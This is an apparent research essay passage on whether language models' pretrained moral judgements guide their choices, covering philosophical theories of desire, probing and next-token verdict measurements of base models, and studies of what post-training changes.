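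Rafael is comfortable with his enthusiasm, whereas Watson's person with a learned aversion to divorce presumably regards the aversion as a leftover. If Kubala is right, a disposition that post-training produced could count as valuing even with no judgement behind it, provided that the model treats the disposition as appropriate and has something like the emotions. This would support the view that trained dispositions are all the valuing a model has, but not the linkage view, which requires the pretrained judgement to contribute to the valuing.

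### Desires as beliefs about reasons

In *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?*, Alex Gregory argues that desiring to do something is the same as believing that one has a normative reason to do it, meaning that something counts in favour of doing it. On this view, judgement and desire are not separate, and wanting to read a novel by Isaac Asimov is the same state as believing that there is reason to read it, perhaps because it will be fun. This would explain why desires respond to evidence. For example, someone whose friend offers them a spare plane ticket to China decides whether they want it by thinking about the sights, the food and the weather.

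The shopping lists suggest the objection that a belief should match the world, whereas a desire should change it. Gregory answers that one state can have both roles. For example, a person's belief that there is reason to quit smoking should match the facts about whether there is such a reason, and it can also make the person quit. The state represents it as true that there is a reason to quit, and represents quitting as something to make true.

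Gregory also discusses Sally, who knows she has very good reasons to stop smoking but keeps smoking. He thinks Sally wants to stop, but her desire doesn't motivate her enough. He compares desire to beer, which has the power to make people drunk but doesn't always do so.

If Gregory is right, a model that believes it has reason to refuse a fraud already wants to refuse, and post-training doesn't need to add a separate desire. But this helps the linkage view only if the model has beliefs about its own reasons. When a base model continues the story of Linda and David, it represents their reasons rather than its own. The view is also hard to test, because a model that helped with every fraud might still want to refuse, just as Sally wants to quit but doesn't.

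David Lewis discussed a thesis with the similar name Desire-as-Belief, which says that a rational agent desires something to the extent that she believes it to be good. As *Desire Expectation Invariance* points out, this doesn't imply that the desire and the belief are the same state, or that people in general want what they believe to be good. The thesis only relates two quantities in a rational agent, which makes it easier to apply to experiments on models. Researchers can estimate how good a model judges each option to be and how strongly it favours that option, and check whether the two match.

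*Pleasure and Desire* (2025) also argues that desires can be correct or incorrect. On this account, a desire represents how valuable an option is in adaptive terms, and helps the creature compute which option has the highest expected value. The resulting intention, rather than the desire, aims at changing the world, although desires also include an automatic urge to move. The direction that Gilg and colleagues found in Gemma resembles a desire in this sense, since it both predicted how strongly the model favoured a task and shifted the model's choices. But adaptive value means value for an organism, and it's unclear what the equivalent would be for a language model.

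### What the state is for

Other accounts focus on a state's function, whether or not the state performs it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire describes theories on which the function of desires is to produce actions. On these theories, a desire that never leads to action can still be a desire, just as an eye that cannot see is still an eye.

Moral judgement purposivism is the view that motivating people is one of the purposes of moral judgement, so a state without this purpose is not a moral judgement. The same reasoning applies to hearts. A defective heart that doesn't pump blood is still a heart, because hearts have the function of pumping blood. A water pump isn't a heart even if someone uses it to pump blood, because it lacks the right history. Similarly, purposivists think that an individual amoralist, who isn't motivated by their moral judgements, makes genuine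 but defective ones. But they deny that members of a community would be making moral judgements at all if no such judgement had ever motivated anyone there.

This account separates base models from post-trained models more clearly than most. Pretraining shaped a base model's evaluative representations because they helped it predict text, so predicting text is presumably their function. If so, they are not moral judgements, however accurate they are. Post-training could give them a second function if it strengthened their influence on the model's behaviour because the resulting behaviour scored well. The function of the model's judgement that fraud is wrong would then be to keep the model from helping with fraud, even on occasions when the judgement failed to do so. If post-training instead built up a separate habit, the representations would keep their original function. Applying this standard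 requires knowing what training changed and why, as well as what the model does now.

Representations can also differ in whether they describe or instruct. Butlin (2020), in *Directive Content*, asks what makes a representation an instruction to perform an action rather than a description of the action as having a certain value. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, similarly distinguishes descriptive content, which concerns what the world is like, from directive states, which shape what a system does. A high number inside a model could mean roughly "this task is good" or "choose this task", and either would predict the model's choices. We might tell them apart by checking what else the model uses the number for. A description of the task as good should also affect what the model says about the task or recommends to others, while an instruction need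 only affect the model's own choice.

Butlin's *Desire in AI* considers arguments for and against attributing desires to AI systems. It notes that developers train many of these systems by reinforcement learning, which resembles a kind of learning associated with desires in humans and animals. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), Butlin argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents and systems trained by supervised learning are not.

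Applied to language models, this argument puts the boundary partway through post-training. SFT is supervised learning, so a model trained only with SFT would not be an agent, while one also trained with RLHF would be. DPO is hard to classify because it trains on preferences but uses a fixed set of answers. The resulting assistants can behave so similarly that this difference in method seems unlikely to decide whether a model wants anything. Still, reinforcement learning rewards a model for the results of its own output, which could plausibly give an evaluation the function of guiding action.

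### Dispositions to act

Motivational theories of desire don't mention judgement. Pineda-Oliva's *Defending the motivational theory of desire* treats a desire as basically a disposition to bring about what one desires. Critics object that such theories fail to distinguish desiring something from judging it good. This is a serious drawback when deciding between the linkage view and the inert-knowledge view, because the theory counts any disposition to refuse fraud as a desire, whether it comes from a judgement or a habit.

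In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) apply several theories of belief and desire to language agents, which are programs that combine a language model with a memory and a planning procedure. They discuss the agents in Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. One agent's initial description included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. The agent met every resident, invited them, asked what activities they would like and used their answers to plan the party.

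Dispositionalists say the agent wants to hold the party if it tends to act in ways that would bring the party about, assuming its beliefs are true. Interpretationists say it has this desire if attributing the desire to it is a good way to make sense of its behaviour. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that the agent meets both standards, and that almost all the theories they consider allow language agents to have beliefs and desires.

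The agent's desire for a party came from a sentence in a text file, though. The argument didn't depend on whether the underlying language model judged the party to be a good idea. A sufficiently capable base model, given the same file and planning procedure, might behave in ways that meet the same standards. An agent can therefore meet these standards without any contribution from a pretrained judgement of good and bad. Butlin accepts that many language agents are genuine agents, although he notes that this isn't obvious when they select their outputs by querying a language model.

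Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, are more cautious. They argue that language models have internal representations of the world but leave open whether models have the robust dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require. Coding agents are some of the best evidence that models do, because these agents break a task into steps, run tests and revise their plans when something fails. But users set the agents' goals, each session starts without memories of the last, and a slight change in wording can change what a model does. Goldstein and Levinstein think this instability may be the most serious problem.

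They suggest two replies. Each conversation might produce a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, so one agent wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. Or a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain the different outputs. The second reply would preserve the idea that a model has desires but weaken the linkage view, because a model that only wanted to please its user would have reason to use its judgement of good and bad only when the user cared about it.

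Some theories of desire require conscious feeling. In *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, Smithies analyses desire as a disposition to feel pleasure in what one imagines. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini observe that if a hedonic theory is right and AI systems cannot be conscious, they cannot have desires. Evidence about a model's choices would then not be enough to show that it wants anything.

A disposition can also be too crude to show much about what someone values. As *AI Welfare and the Problem of Genuine Desire* explains, many philosophers who think that satisfying desires is good for people make an exception for certain compulsions. A motivational theory counts the disposition of Watson's kleptomaniac to steal as a desire, but this desire is little evidence of what the kleptomaniac values.

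### Three models that look alike in training

A minimal standard is a useful starting point for deciding between the linkage view and the inert-knowledge view. It requires the judgement itself to influence what the model does, regularly and in a range of situations. Scheffler would also require emotions and Smithies would require pleasure, so meeting this standard wouldn't satisfy everyone. But if a model's judgement failed this standard, the linkage view would be wrong about that model.

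A simple example shows what this standard requires and how a model could seem to meet it. Suppose a model gives each request a judgement score $g$, which is $-2$ for a request to do something bad and $+2$ for a request to do something good. The chance that it carries out the request is

$$P(\text{act}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-kg}},$$

where $k$ is the strength of the connection between judgement and action.

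If $k = 0$, the model helps with 50% of requests whether they are good or bad, so its judgement has no effect on what it does. The score could still be perfectly accurate, and a probe could read it from the activations without error. If $k = 1.5$, the judgement controls what the model does. The exponent $kg$ is $-3$ for bad requests and $+3$ for good ones, so the model helps with about 5% of bad requests and about 95% of good ones.

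A third model could have the same judgement scores but act on a surface cue $c$, such as whether the request contains words like "scam" and "steal". The cue is $-2$ if the request contains such words and $+2$ if it doesn't, and the model's chance of acting is $1/(1 + e^{-1.5c})$. If every bad request in training contained these words and no good request did, then $c$ equalled $g$ on every training request, and on those requests the model behaves exactly like the one whose judgement governs.

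The models behave differently when only one of the two quantities changes. For example, a request to deceive pensioners, worded in polite business language, is bad but lacks the cue, while a request to help write a leaflet warning pensioners about scams contains the cue but is good. The models' chances of helping with these requests are as follows.

| Request | $g$ | $c$ | Inert judgement | Governing judgement | Surface cue |
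|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary good request | +2 | +2 | 50% | 95% | 95% |
| Ordinary bad request | −2 | −2 | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| Fraud in polite language | −2 | +2 | 50% | 5% | 95% |
| Leaflet about scams | +2 | −2 | 50% | 95% | 5% |

Ordinary requests, however many there are, provide no evidence about whether the judgement or the cue is responsible, but a single unusual request provides a good deal. The model is $0.953/0.047 = e^3$, or about 20, times as likely to help with the politely worded fraud if it follows the cue as it is if it follows its judgement.

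A real model might combine the two, with a chance of acting of $1/(1 + e^{-(kg + mc)})$, where $m$ is the strength of the cue's influence. On ordinary requests $g$ and $c$ are equal, so only the sum $k + m$ affects behaviour. With $k = 0.5$ and $m = 1$, the model behaves the same in training as the governing model. But on the politely worded fraud, $kg + mc = 0.5 \times (-2) + 1 \times 2 = 1$, so the model helps about 73% of the time. Without the judgement it would help about 88% of the time, so the judgement has some influence, but too little to prevent most of the fraud. Whether a judgement guides action can therefore be a matter of degree.

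Researchers can also try to change $g$ directly by steering. Changing only $g$ will change the governing model's choices but not the cue-following model's. However, if researchers find the steering direction by training a probe on ordinary requests, the direction may encode the cue as well as the judgement, because the two match in those requests. The training data therefore needs to include examples in which they differ.

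Even a governing judgement might matter to the model only as a means, for example if the model avoids what it judges bad because bad acts usually displease raters. According to Kubala, people who value something only as a means would give it up without a sense of loss if they could get the same benefits some other way. Nobody knows how to detect a sense of loss in a model, but researchers can test whether the model still avoids acts it judges bad when raters would approve of them.

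### Six tests

The accounts above suggest six questions to ask about a model. A positive answer to one of them is not enough to establish valuing.

- **Does the judgement predict choice?** How good the model judges an option to be should predict whether it picks that option, including for options that researchers didn't use to fit the relationship. An inert judgement fails this test, but a model that follows a surface cue can pass it.
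- **Does it track changed preferences?** If an instruction or new information reverses what the model favours, its evaluation of the options should reverse too. A score that stays the same is more likely to represent the topic, or what people in general would say.
- **Does it cause choice?** Changing the judgement while leaving everything else alone should change what the model does.
- **Does it motivate effort?** A model that values an outcome should do better work when the outcome depends on it. The experiments in *Do LLMs Have Desires?* suggest that models' stated preferences do not have this effect.
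- **Does the connection hold in new situations?** It should hold for unfamiliar kinds of wrongdoing, and when the model works as an agent as well as when it gives advice.
- **Does it belong to a stable subject?** The judgement and the choice should belong to the same thing, whether that is the network, a persona or a single conversation, and it should last long enough for talk of its values to make sense.

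## Measuring what a base model already judges good and bad

Most of these tests compare a model's judgement with its behaviour, so they need a measure of the judgement that is independent of the behaviour. The linkage view also requires the judgement to exist before post-training, so researchers have to look for it in a base model. Asking the model directly is unreliable because a base model may not answer. Researchers instead compare the probabilities it gives to words such as "right" and "wrong", train probes on its activations, or treat its probabilities as a score for how good a text is.

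### Comparing the probabilities of verdicts

A researcher can give a base model the text "Mocking a crying child at the playground is" and check whether "wrong" gets a higher probability than "right" as the next word. Early work included the ETHICS dataset, short scenarios with moral labels that Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2021.

Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, applied the method to seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. They wrote pairs of phrases that differ in a word or two, such as comforting and mocking a crying child. Five annotators, who didn't know what the study expected, judged which version of each pair was better and by what standard. Their ratings left 227 pairs. For each phrase, Liga and colleagues computed

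$$S = \sum_{w \in W^+} p(w) - \sum_{w \in W^-} p(w),$$

where $W^+$ contains 14 positive words ("acceptable", "right", "good" and so on), $W^-$ contains 14 negative ones, and $p(w)$ is the probability that the model gives to word $w$ as the next token. The difference in $S$ between the two versions of a pair is the model's judgement of that pair.

The method works well on clear cases. When one acceptable and one unacceptable scenario were drawn at random from 400 one-sentence scenarios in ETHICS, the weakest model scored the acceptable one higher 73% of the time, and a typical model did so about 90% of the time. A model therefore doesn't need post-training to predict which acts people condemn.

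The size of the score is harder to interpret, because it depends on how much probability the verdict words receive in total. Liga and colleagues usually put two example sentences before each phrase, one calling a sunny day at the beach good and one calling a flat tyre bad. When they removed these sentences and ended the prompt at "is", the 28 verdict words together received only 2 to 3% of the probability. Suppose that with the examples a model gives 40% to positive words and 10% to negative ones after "comforting", and the reverse after "mocking". The gap is then $0.30 - (-0.30) = 0.60$. If the percentages are instead 2% and 0.5%, the odds are still four to one, but the gap is only 0.03. For prompts without the examples, Liga and colleagues therefore compared the logarithms of the odds, and the models still ranked 94 to 97% of pairs correctly. But most writers wouldn't pass judgement at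 that point in the text, so this comparison measures only what the model predicts they would say if they did.

The gap also depends on the prompt's wording. When the prompt ended in "is morally" rather than "is", the median gap rose from 0.71 to 1.00 on moral pairs but fell from 0.64 to 0.37 on pairs about things, such as a harvest after good or bad weather. A larger gap may therefore mean only that the wording suits the subject.

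The score also covers more than morality. Liga and colleagues located ten attention heads in each model, components that bring in information from earlier tokens, that strongly affect the verdict. Disabling these heads removed 37 to 39% of the typical model's difference between acceptable and unacceptable ETHICS scenarios, against 1 to 3% for ten random heads. But disabling them removed as much of the difference when the pair concerned prudence, manners, taste or the quality of evidence. When the prompt left out the word "morally", the same was true for winning or losing a raffle, where nobody's conduct is in question. The models can distinguish these standards, since after five examples each model named the annotators' standard for 81 to 92% of prompts. Even so, a low score for fraud could mean that the model represents fraud as unfortunate or unwise rather than wrong.

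Two base models can also give different verdicts. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, used 54 versions of prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and ranked 82 nouns by the probability each model gave them. The base version of Llama 3.2 3B ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than the base version of Gemma 2 2B did. Gemma ranked words about relationships, such as "love", higher than Llama did. When the prompt asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed. If Llama simply used the word "success" more often, it would have ranked the word higher in both cases.

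Comparing probabilities between models can also mislead by giving junk text a higher score than a real answer. The natural measure of how much more likely a word is in a second model is $\log q - \log p$, where $p$ and $q$ are its probabilities in the first and second models. Junk text whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million scores 6.9, while a real answer that rises from 10% to 50% scores only 1.6. Christian and colleagues therefore multiply the difference by the average probability, $\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)$, which gives the real answer a score of about 0.48 and the junk almost zero.

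All of these scores depend on evaluative words or on the model's answers to evaluative questions. Liga and colleagues also tested choices by showing each pair as two labelled options, followed by "I choose Option". The typical model picked the better version in 90% of pairs. However, only about half of the models were affected more by disabling the ten heads than by disabling any of the random sets of heads, so a model's choices may not always depend on the components that produce its verdicts.

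### Reading evaluations with probes

With a probe, researchers can read a base model's activations whatever it would write next, which avoids the problem of getting it to state a judgement. In 2022 Schramowski and colleagues found that models arrange moral judgements internally in ways that match people's views of right and wrong. Probing studies now report very high accuracies, but how to interpret them depends on which texts the probe has to tell apart.

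*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tracked a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model through early pretraining, with a snapshot every thousand steps. One set of probes had to distinguish sentences such as "She betrayed the woman" from sentences such as "She greeted the woman". By step 4,000, after roughly 8 billion tokens, their accuracy averaged about 95%. But the word "betrayed" is enough to tell these two sentences apart, so a probe that detects words with bad associations would do as well here as one that detects a judgement about the act.

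Reblitz-Richardson also wrote 200 harder pairs, which keep the act the same and change its moral standing through milder words. In one pair, a woman lies to her parents to protect her younger brother or to humiliate him. In another, a man gives his last loaf to a hungry stranger or a wealthy one. Probes began to separate these pairs around step 5,000, compared with step 1,000 for the easy ones. Individual words still help, since "humiliate" usually describes something bad, and a program that only counted words reached 63% accuracy. Reblitz-Richardson therefore trained probes on three types of pair, such as those that change the motive, and tested them on a fourth type that shared almost none of the telling words. The probes transferred, and this is better evidence than raw accuracy that the model combines the words into something like an evaluation of the act.

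High accuracy can also hide differences between models. Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned the OLMo model on stories with a moral, on bare statements such as "Stealing is wrong", or on text unrelated to morality. The best probes scored almost the same in all three cases, 74 to 75%. But with random noise added to the activations, the probes failed at lower noise levels, on average, when the model had been fine-tuned on the bare statements. Comparing layers this way can mislead, because activations in later layers are about eight times as large, so a fixed amount of noise disturbs them less.

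Small sample size is another problem. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) trained probes for moral foundations, which are one psychological theory's categories of moral concern, such as care, fairness, loyalty and authority. For every foundation, the probe on the best layer of the same OLMo model was 100% accurate. But each test used only 8 to 16 examples, and a perfect score on 16 examples is compatible with a true accuracy of about 79%. Choosing the best of 16 layers makes a perfect score even more likely.

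In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) used a more demanding test. They found a direction for each of five moral foundations from short invented scenarios, then checked whether the directions could pick out real Reddit posts that people had labelled. This worked for every foundation in all seven base models, though some of the separations were small and the weakest was only a little better than chance.

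These directions also don't show whether a base model judges something good or bad. Yu and colleagues built them by contrasting breaches of one moral foundation with breaches of another or of social convention, so both sides of each contrast describe someone doing something they shouldn't. The directions show that a base model represents the kind of wrong involved. For example, a post praising a devoted nurse and one condemning a careless nurse could both score high for care.

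Liga and colleagues' results illustrate why a probe's success is weak evidence of what a model uses. They trained a classifier to tell, from the output of the ten heads that affect the verdict, whether a phrase was about morality, prudence, manners, taste or evidence. It was right 83% of the time. A classifier trained on ten random heads was just as accurate, although those heads had far less effect on the verdict.

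### Predicting preferences from a base model's activations

The probes described so far were trained on labels that people supplied. Gilg and colleagues' study of Gemma-3-27B starts instead from a model's own choices. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* describes an earlier version of the experiment, which included the base model.

The study used 10,000 tasks from five sources, including real user requests, competition mathematics, harmful requests and requests that set one value against another. Each prompt instructed the post-trained Gemma to choose one of two tasks and complete it. Each task appeared in about 15 comparisons, and an algorithm favoured pairs whose estimated utilities were close, since those comparisons are the most informative.

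From these choices they estimated a utility $\mu$ for each task, such that

$$P(\text{A over B}) = \Phi(\mu_A - \mu_B),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If two tasks have the same utility, the model picks each half the time. A gap of 1 means that it picks the better-liked task 84% of the time, and a gap of 2 means about 98%. One can think of the model as having a noisy impression of how much it favours each task and taking whichever comes out higher. The fitting procedure looks for the utilities that make the observed choices most probable. Repeating the measurement with different random seeds gave nearly the same utilities, with a correlation of 0.94. Gemma strongly favoured mathematics and fiction and avoided harmful requests.

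Gilg and colleagues next used regression to fit a linear probe that predicts utilities from activations. They showed the model each task alone, with no choice to make, and recorded the activation at the end of the prompt in layer 31 of 62. They penalised large weights to prevent the probe from memorising the training tasks. Because the model saw only one task at a time, the probe couldn't have learned to compare two options. It had to use information about a single task to predict how the model would choose later.

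On new tasks from the same topics, the probe's predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.86. Given two tasks, it correctly predicted which one the model would choose 77% of the time. Even the utilities predict only about 87% of choices correctly, because the choices are noisy.

To check that the probe hadn't just learned which topics Gemma favours, Gilg and colleagues sorted the tasks into 12 topics, trained the probe on 11 and tested it on the one left out. They did the same with activations from the base version of Gemma and with an embedding of the task's text. An embedding is a list of numbers that summarises the text's content, computed here by a small separate program. The results are below, with the share of variance calculated as the square of the correlation.

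| Input to the probe | Correlation on unseen topics | Share of variance in utility |
|---|---|---|
| Post-trained Gemma | 0.82 | 67% |
| Base Gemma | 0.63 | 40% |
| Text embedding | 0.35 | 12% |

The post-trained model's advantage over the base model was largest on safety topics, such as harmful requests and security, and on mathematics and coding. Developers concentrate on these areas in post-training.

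All three probes predict the post-trained model's choices, so the middle row does not measure what the base model prefers. The 0.63 means that the base model's activations already contain a good deal of information about what the post-trained model will favour, including on topics the probe was not trained on.

Gilg and colleagues offer two readings of this. One is that pretraining teaches a model to represent the values of whichever character it is writing, and that the model reuses this ability for every character, including the later assistant. On this reading, any agent would be the character rather than the network. The other is that the base model has only descriptive features that happen to correlate with what the assistant will favour. They compare this to a system that represents "this action leads to food", which would predict what a hungry animal wants but describes the action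 without evaluating it. Post-training might then make the model use these features as evaluations, which would be close to the linkage view.

Two problems came up when other researchers discussed the results. The text embedding came from a program with only 22 million parameters, a weak comparison for a model with 27 billion. When the experimenters used a much larger embedding program instead, it predicted the utilities almost as well as the base model did. This favours the descriptive reading, because it suggests the base model adds little to what a good summary of the text contains. But in their later paper, Gilg and colleagues point out that such a program may itself represent evaluations, since these are useful for modelling language. A near tie therefore can't show that the information is purely descriptive.

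The two versions of Gemma were also not measured in quite the same way. The post-trained model's activations came from a special token that marks the start of the model's turn. The base model never learned to use that token, so its activations came from the last token of the task. Post-training may teach a model to gather information about the whole request at the special token, which would make a probe there more accurate even if the model had learned nothing new about what is worth doing. The gap between 0.63 and 0.82 could therefore reflect the difference in tokens as well as a change in evaluation.

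A better test of the two readings would keep the task fixed and change the character doing it. In the post-trained model, the probe's scores follow preferences that a prompt induces, such as a hatred of cheese. If scores from the base model also followed the preferences of whichever character the model was writing, this would support the first reading.

### Using next-token scores as a reward

*Generalist Reward Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) makes the bolder claim that a language model already contains a reward model like those developers train for RLHF, and that this reward model can be calculated from the language model's next-token scores.

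Their argument uses inverse reinforcement learning, a method for working out what someone wants from what they do. The method assumes that the person acts more or less optimally, so that actions they take often must serve their goals well. Li and colleagues treat writing as a series of actions, each of which adds a token $a_h$ to the text so far, $s_h$. Before a model produces probabilities, it computes a raw score $Q(s,a)$ for every possible token $a$. The probabilities are

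$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')/\alpha}},$$

where $\alpha$ sets how strongly differences in score affect the probabilities. Li and colleagues prove that the raw scores from ordinary next-token training also solve a standard inverse reinforcement learning problem. In that problem, $Q(s,a)$ stands for the total future reward of writing $a$ next.

The reward for a single token is then its score minus the value of the position it leads to. If $V(s) = \alpha \log \sum_{a} e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}$ is the value of a position, this gives

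$$r(s_h, a_h) = \alpha \log \pi(a_h \mid s_h) + V(s_h) - V(s_{h+1}).$$

Adding up the rewards over a whole response $\tau$ makes the values of all the intermediate positions cancel, which leaves

$$r(\tau) = \alpha \log \pi(\tau \mid s_1) + V(s_1).$$

The last term depends only on the prompt $s_1$, so it is the same for every response to that prompt. The response with the highest reward is the one to which the model assigns the highest probability.

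The main objection is that this formula rewards likely responses, which are not necessarily good ones. Li and colleagues note that a response which occurs often in the training data will receive a higher reward, so a popular misconception can score higher than a less common truth. Length also affects the score. With $\alpha = 1$, and leaving out the shared term, a ten-token platitude whose tokens each have a probability of 0.5 scores $10 \log 0.5 \approx -6.9$. A careful forty-token answer whose tokens each have a higher probability, 0.7, still scores lower, at $40 \log 0.7 \approx -14.3$.

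The proof doesn't remove this difficulty, because it assumes that the writers pursued one true reward and pursued it well. That may be reasonable for expert solutions to mathematics problems, but not for a pretraining corpus, whose writers had many conflicting aims. Inverse reinforcement learning can find a reward that would explain almost any behaviour, so finding one doesn't show that anyone judged the result to be good.

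The method nevertheless performs well on some tests. On RM-Bench, which checks whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher, it averaged 70.2%, against 70.1% for the best of four reward models trained on preferences. But the model used was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been post-trained to give good responses. The responses it assigns high probability are therefore more likely to be good, so the result is weak evidence about base models.

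Li and colleagues trained a base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using its own initial scores as the reward. Its average on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8. The model improved without human preferences, but this needn't involve a judgement of quality. Maximising this reward pushes the model towards its most probable response, which presumably helps in mathematics because right solutions tend to agree with each other more than wrong ones do. Nothing similar guarantees that the most probable response to a request for help with fraud is a refusal.

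The reward measures evaluation better when the scored text is itself a verdict. Li and colleagues point out that a researcher can add the question "Is the answer correct?" after a response and use the probability of "Yes" as the response's reward. This is the same comparison of verdicts as before, in different notation. This method no longer rewards a response for being common, but it favors whichever verdict is common in texts of that kind.

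### Whose verdict a base model gives

All of these methods measure something that depends on who seems to be writing. A simplified formula makes this clear. If $x$ is the text so far and $v$ is a verdict, then

$$P(v \mid x) = \sum_a P(a \mid x)\, P(v \mid x, a),$$

where $a$ ranges over the kinds of author who might have written $x$. The model's verdict is an average of what these authors would say, weighted by how likely each of them is to be the one writing.

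Suppose an employee gives her company's internal emails to a newspaper, and the model has to complete "What she did was". "Right" is a likely continuation if the text begins as a column by an investigative journalist, and "wrong" is likely if it begins as a training manual for the company's compliance staff. Suppose also that the journalist would approve with probability 0.9 and the compliance officer with probability 0.1, and that each opening makes the matching author 90% likely and the other 10% likely. The probability of approval is then $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$ after the first opening and 0.18 after the second. The act is the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from the model's estimate of who is writing.

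Changing the motive for an act is different from changing the author who judges it. In Reblitz-Richardson's example, a lie to protect a brother and a lie to humiliate him are morally different acts, so a single author should judge them differently. In the leaked-emails case, the authors disagree about the same act. An experiment that changes both motive and author at once can't show whether the model has responded to the act or to the author.

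Small changes in how a story is told can change a model's moral verdict. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models on personal stories in which someone asks whether they were in the wrong. Retelling a story in the third person flipped 27.3% of the verdicts. Replacing "AITA", the usual opening for such stories on a Reddit forum, with "Am I at fault" flipped 21.3%. Plausibly, these changes suggest a different kind of text with a different kind of commenter. But the third-person retelling also made the stories clumsier, with phrases like "the main person dated their partner", so this may not be the only cause.

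A base model can also write like an author whom the prompt doesn't suggest. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues, 2026) describes tests from 2021 in which an early base version of GPT-3 summarised laws, speeches and philosophical works from several countries. Its summaries presented Australia's firearm policy as a threat to liberty, and turned an appeal by Angela Merkel on humanitarian grounds into a case for controlling immigration. More than 93% of GPT-3's training text was in English, much of it American, and Johnson and colleagues suggest that the model defaulted to the values most common in that text. Their study was exploratory and the model is old, but it shows that a base model may not continue with an author's values even when the prompt states them clearly. The difference that Christian and colleagues found between Gemma and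 Llama may have a similar cause, if the two models' training corpora contain different mixtures of writers.

The problem affects rewards and probes as well. Li and colleagues gave their reward instructions for different subjects and tested how often it chose the preferred response to academic questions. It did so 77% of the time with academic instructions but only 30% of the time with entertainment instructions, which is worse than guessing. They regard this as an advantage because users can adapt the reward to their needs, but it makes the reward a less reliable measure of what the model itself judges good. A probe trained on texts that all have the same kind of author could find a direction that represents what that kind of author approves of, and a researcher might mistake it for the model's own evaluation.

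Researchers can deal with part of this by stating who the author is and varying it. If a base model approves of the leak when writing as the journalist and condemns it when writing as the compliance officer, it has predicted both correctly, which is good evidence of evaluative knowledge but no evidence that the model sides with either. Averaging over many authors doesn't help, because the result depends on which authors the researcher includes.

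Some verdicts should hardly change, whoever is writing. One of the ETHICS scenarios that Liga and colleagues used is "I smothered the crying baby in my arms", and few writers would call that acceptable. A verdict that stays the same for every writer is the best candidate for a judgement of the model's own, but a base model that only predicted what people write would also give it, because people agree on such cases.

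## Measuring what post-training changes

A base model can predict which acts people condemn. The linkage view and the inert-knowledge view disagree about what post-training does with this information, so comparing models before and after post-training is useful. Researchers have measured how large the change is, where in the network it happens and which way it moves a model's answers. Most of their experiments concern arithmetic, translation, authorship or truth, so they provide only indirect evidence about judgements of good and bad.

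### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In 2023, developers were using up to millions of examples to turn base models into assistants. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued in *LIMA* that 1,000 well-chosen examples could be enough. They were the first to state the superficial alignment hypothesis. In their version, post-training (which they call alignment) adds almost no knowledge or ability and teaches a model which "subdistribution of formats" to use with users. For example, a base model can write a forum joke or an instruction manual. On this hypothesis, post-training mostly teaches it to give users something closer to the manual.

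To test the idea, the researchers made a model called LIMA by fine-tuning a LLaMa base model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 requests and responses, with no preference training. Three quarters of the examples came from community websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with other models' answers. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time, and at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 65% of the time. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

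Only 13 of LIMA's 1,000 training examples showed the assistant refusing all or part of a harmful request. Yet LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, including 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. Thirteen examples can hardly teach a model what people condemn, so it was presumably using what it had learned in pretraining. But it was more likely to respond unsafely when the malicious intent was only implicit. A model that follows surface cues would fail this way, and so would one that didn't recognize what the user was planning. The sample of malicious prompts is also so small that 6 safe responses out of 10 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

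Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for more direct evidence by comparing models token by token. They had the post-trained chat version of Llama 2 answer 1,000 requests. At each position they gave the base version the request and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the token that the chat version wrote next. The base version ranked this token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. The tokens it ranked lower were mostly stylistic words, such as "Thank" and "However", or words used in refusals and warnings, such as "sorry" and "cannot". The two versions differed most near the start of an answer.

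These percentages understate the effect of post-training on refusals, because the base model predicts each token from what the chat model has already written. Once an answer begins with "Sorry, I can't help with that", the base model can easily continue in the same way. For example, the two models might disagree about only the first token of a 100-token refusal to help with a fraud, with the chat model giving "Sorry" a probability of 90% and the base model giving it 1%. They would agree on 99% of the tokens, but when each writes its own answer, the chat model would usually refuse and the base model usually wouldn't.

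Lin and colleagues also tried replacing post-training with a prompt that put a general instruction and three sample answers, written in the style of a careful assistant, before each request. With this prompt, strong base models matched or outperformed their post-trained versions on 1,000 varied instructions. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025) gave base models sample answers and rough hints about what the answer should contain. The resulting answers were as similar to post-trained models' answers as those answers are to each other.

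A base model can therefore already produce most of what an assistant writes, including its cautious answers. But someone could use the same method to produce a con artist by changing the sample answers. The experiments show that a base model can write the careful assistant as one character among others, but they don't show that it leans towards that character.

### Measuring the change in bits

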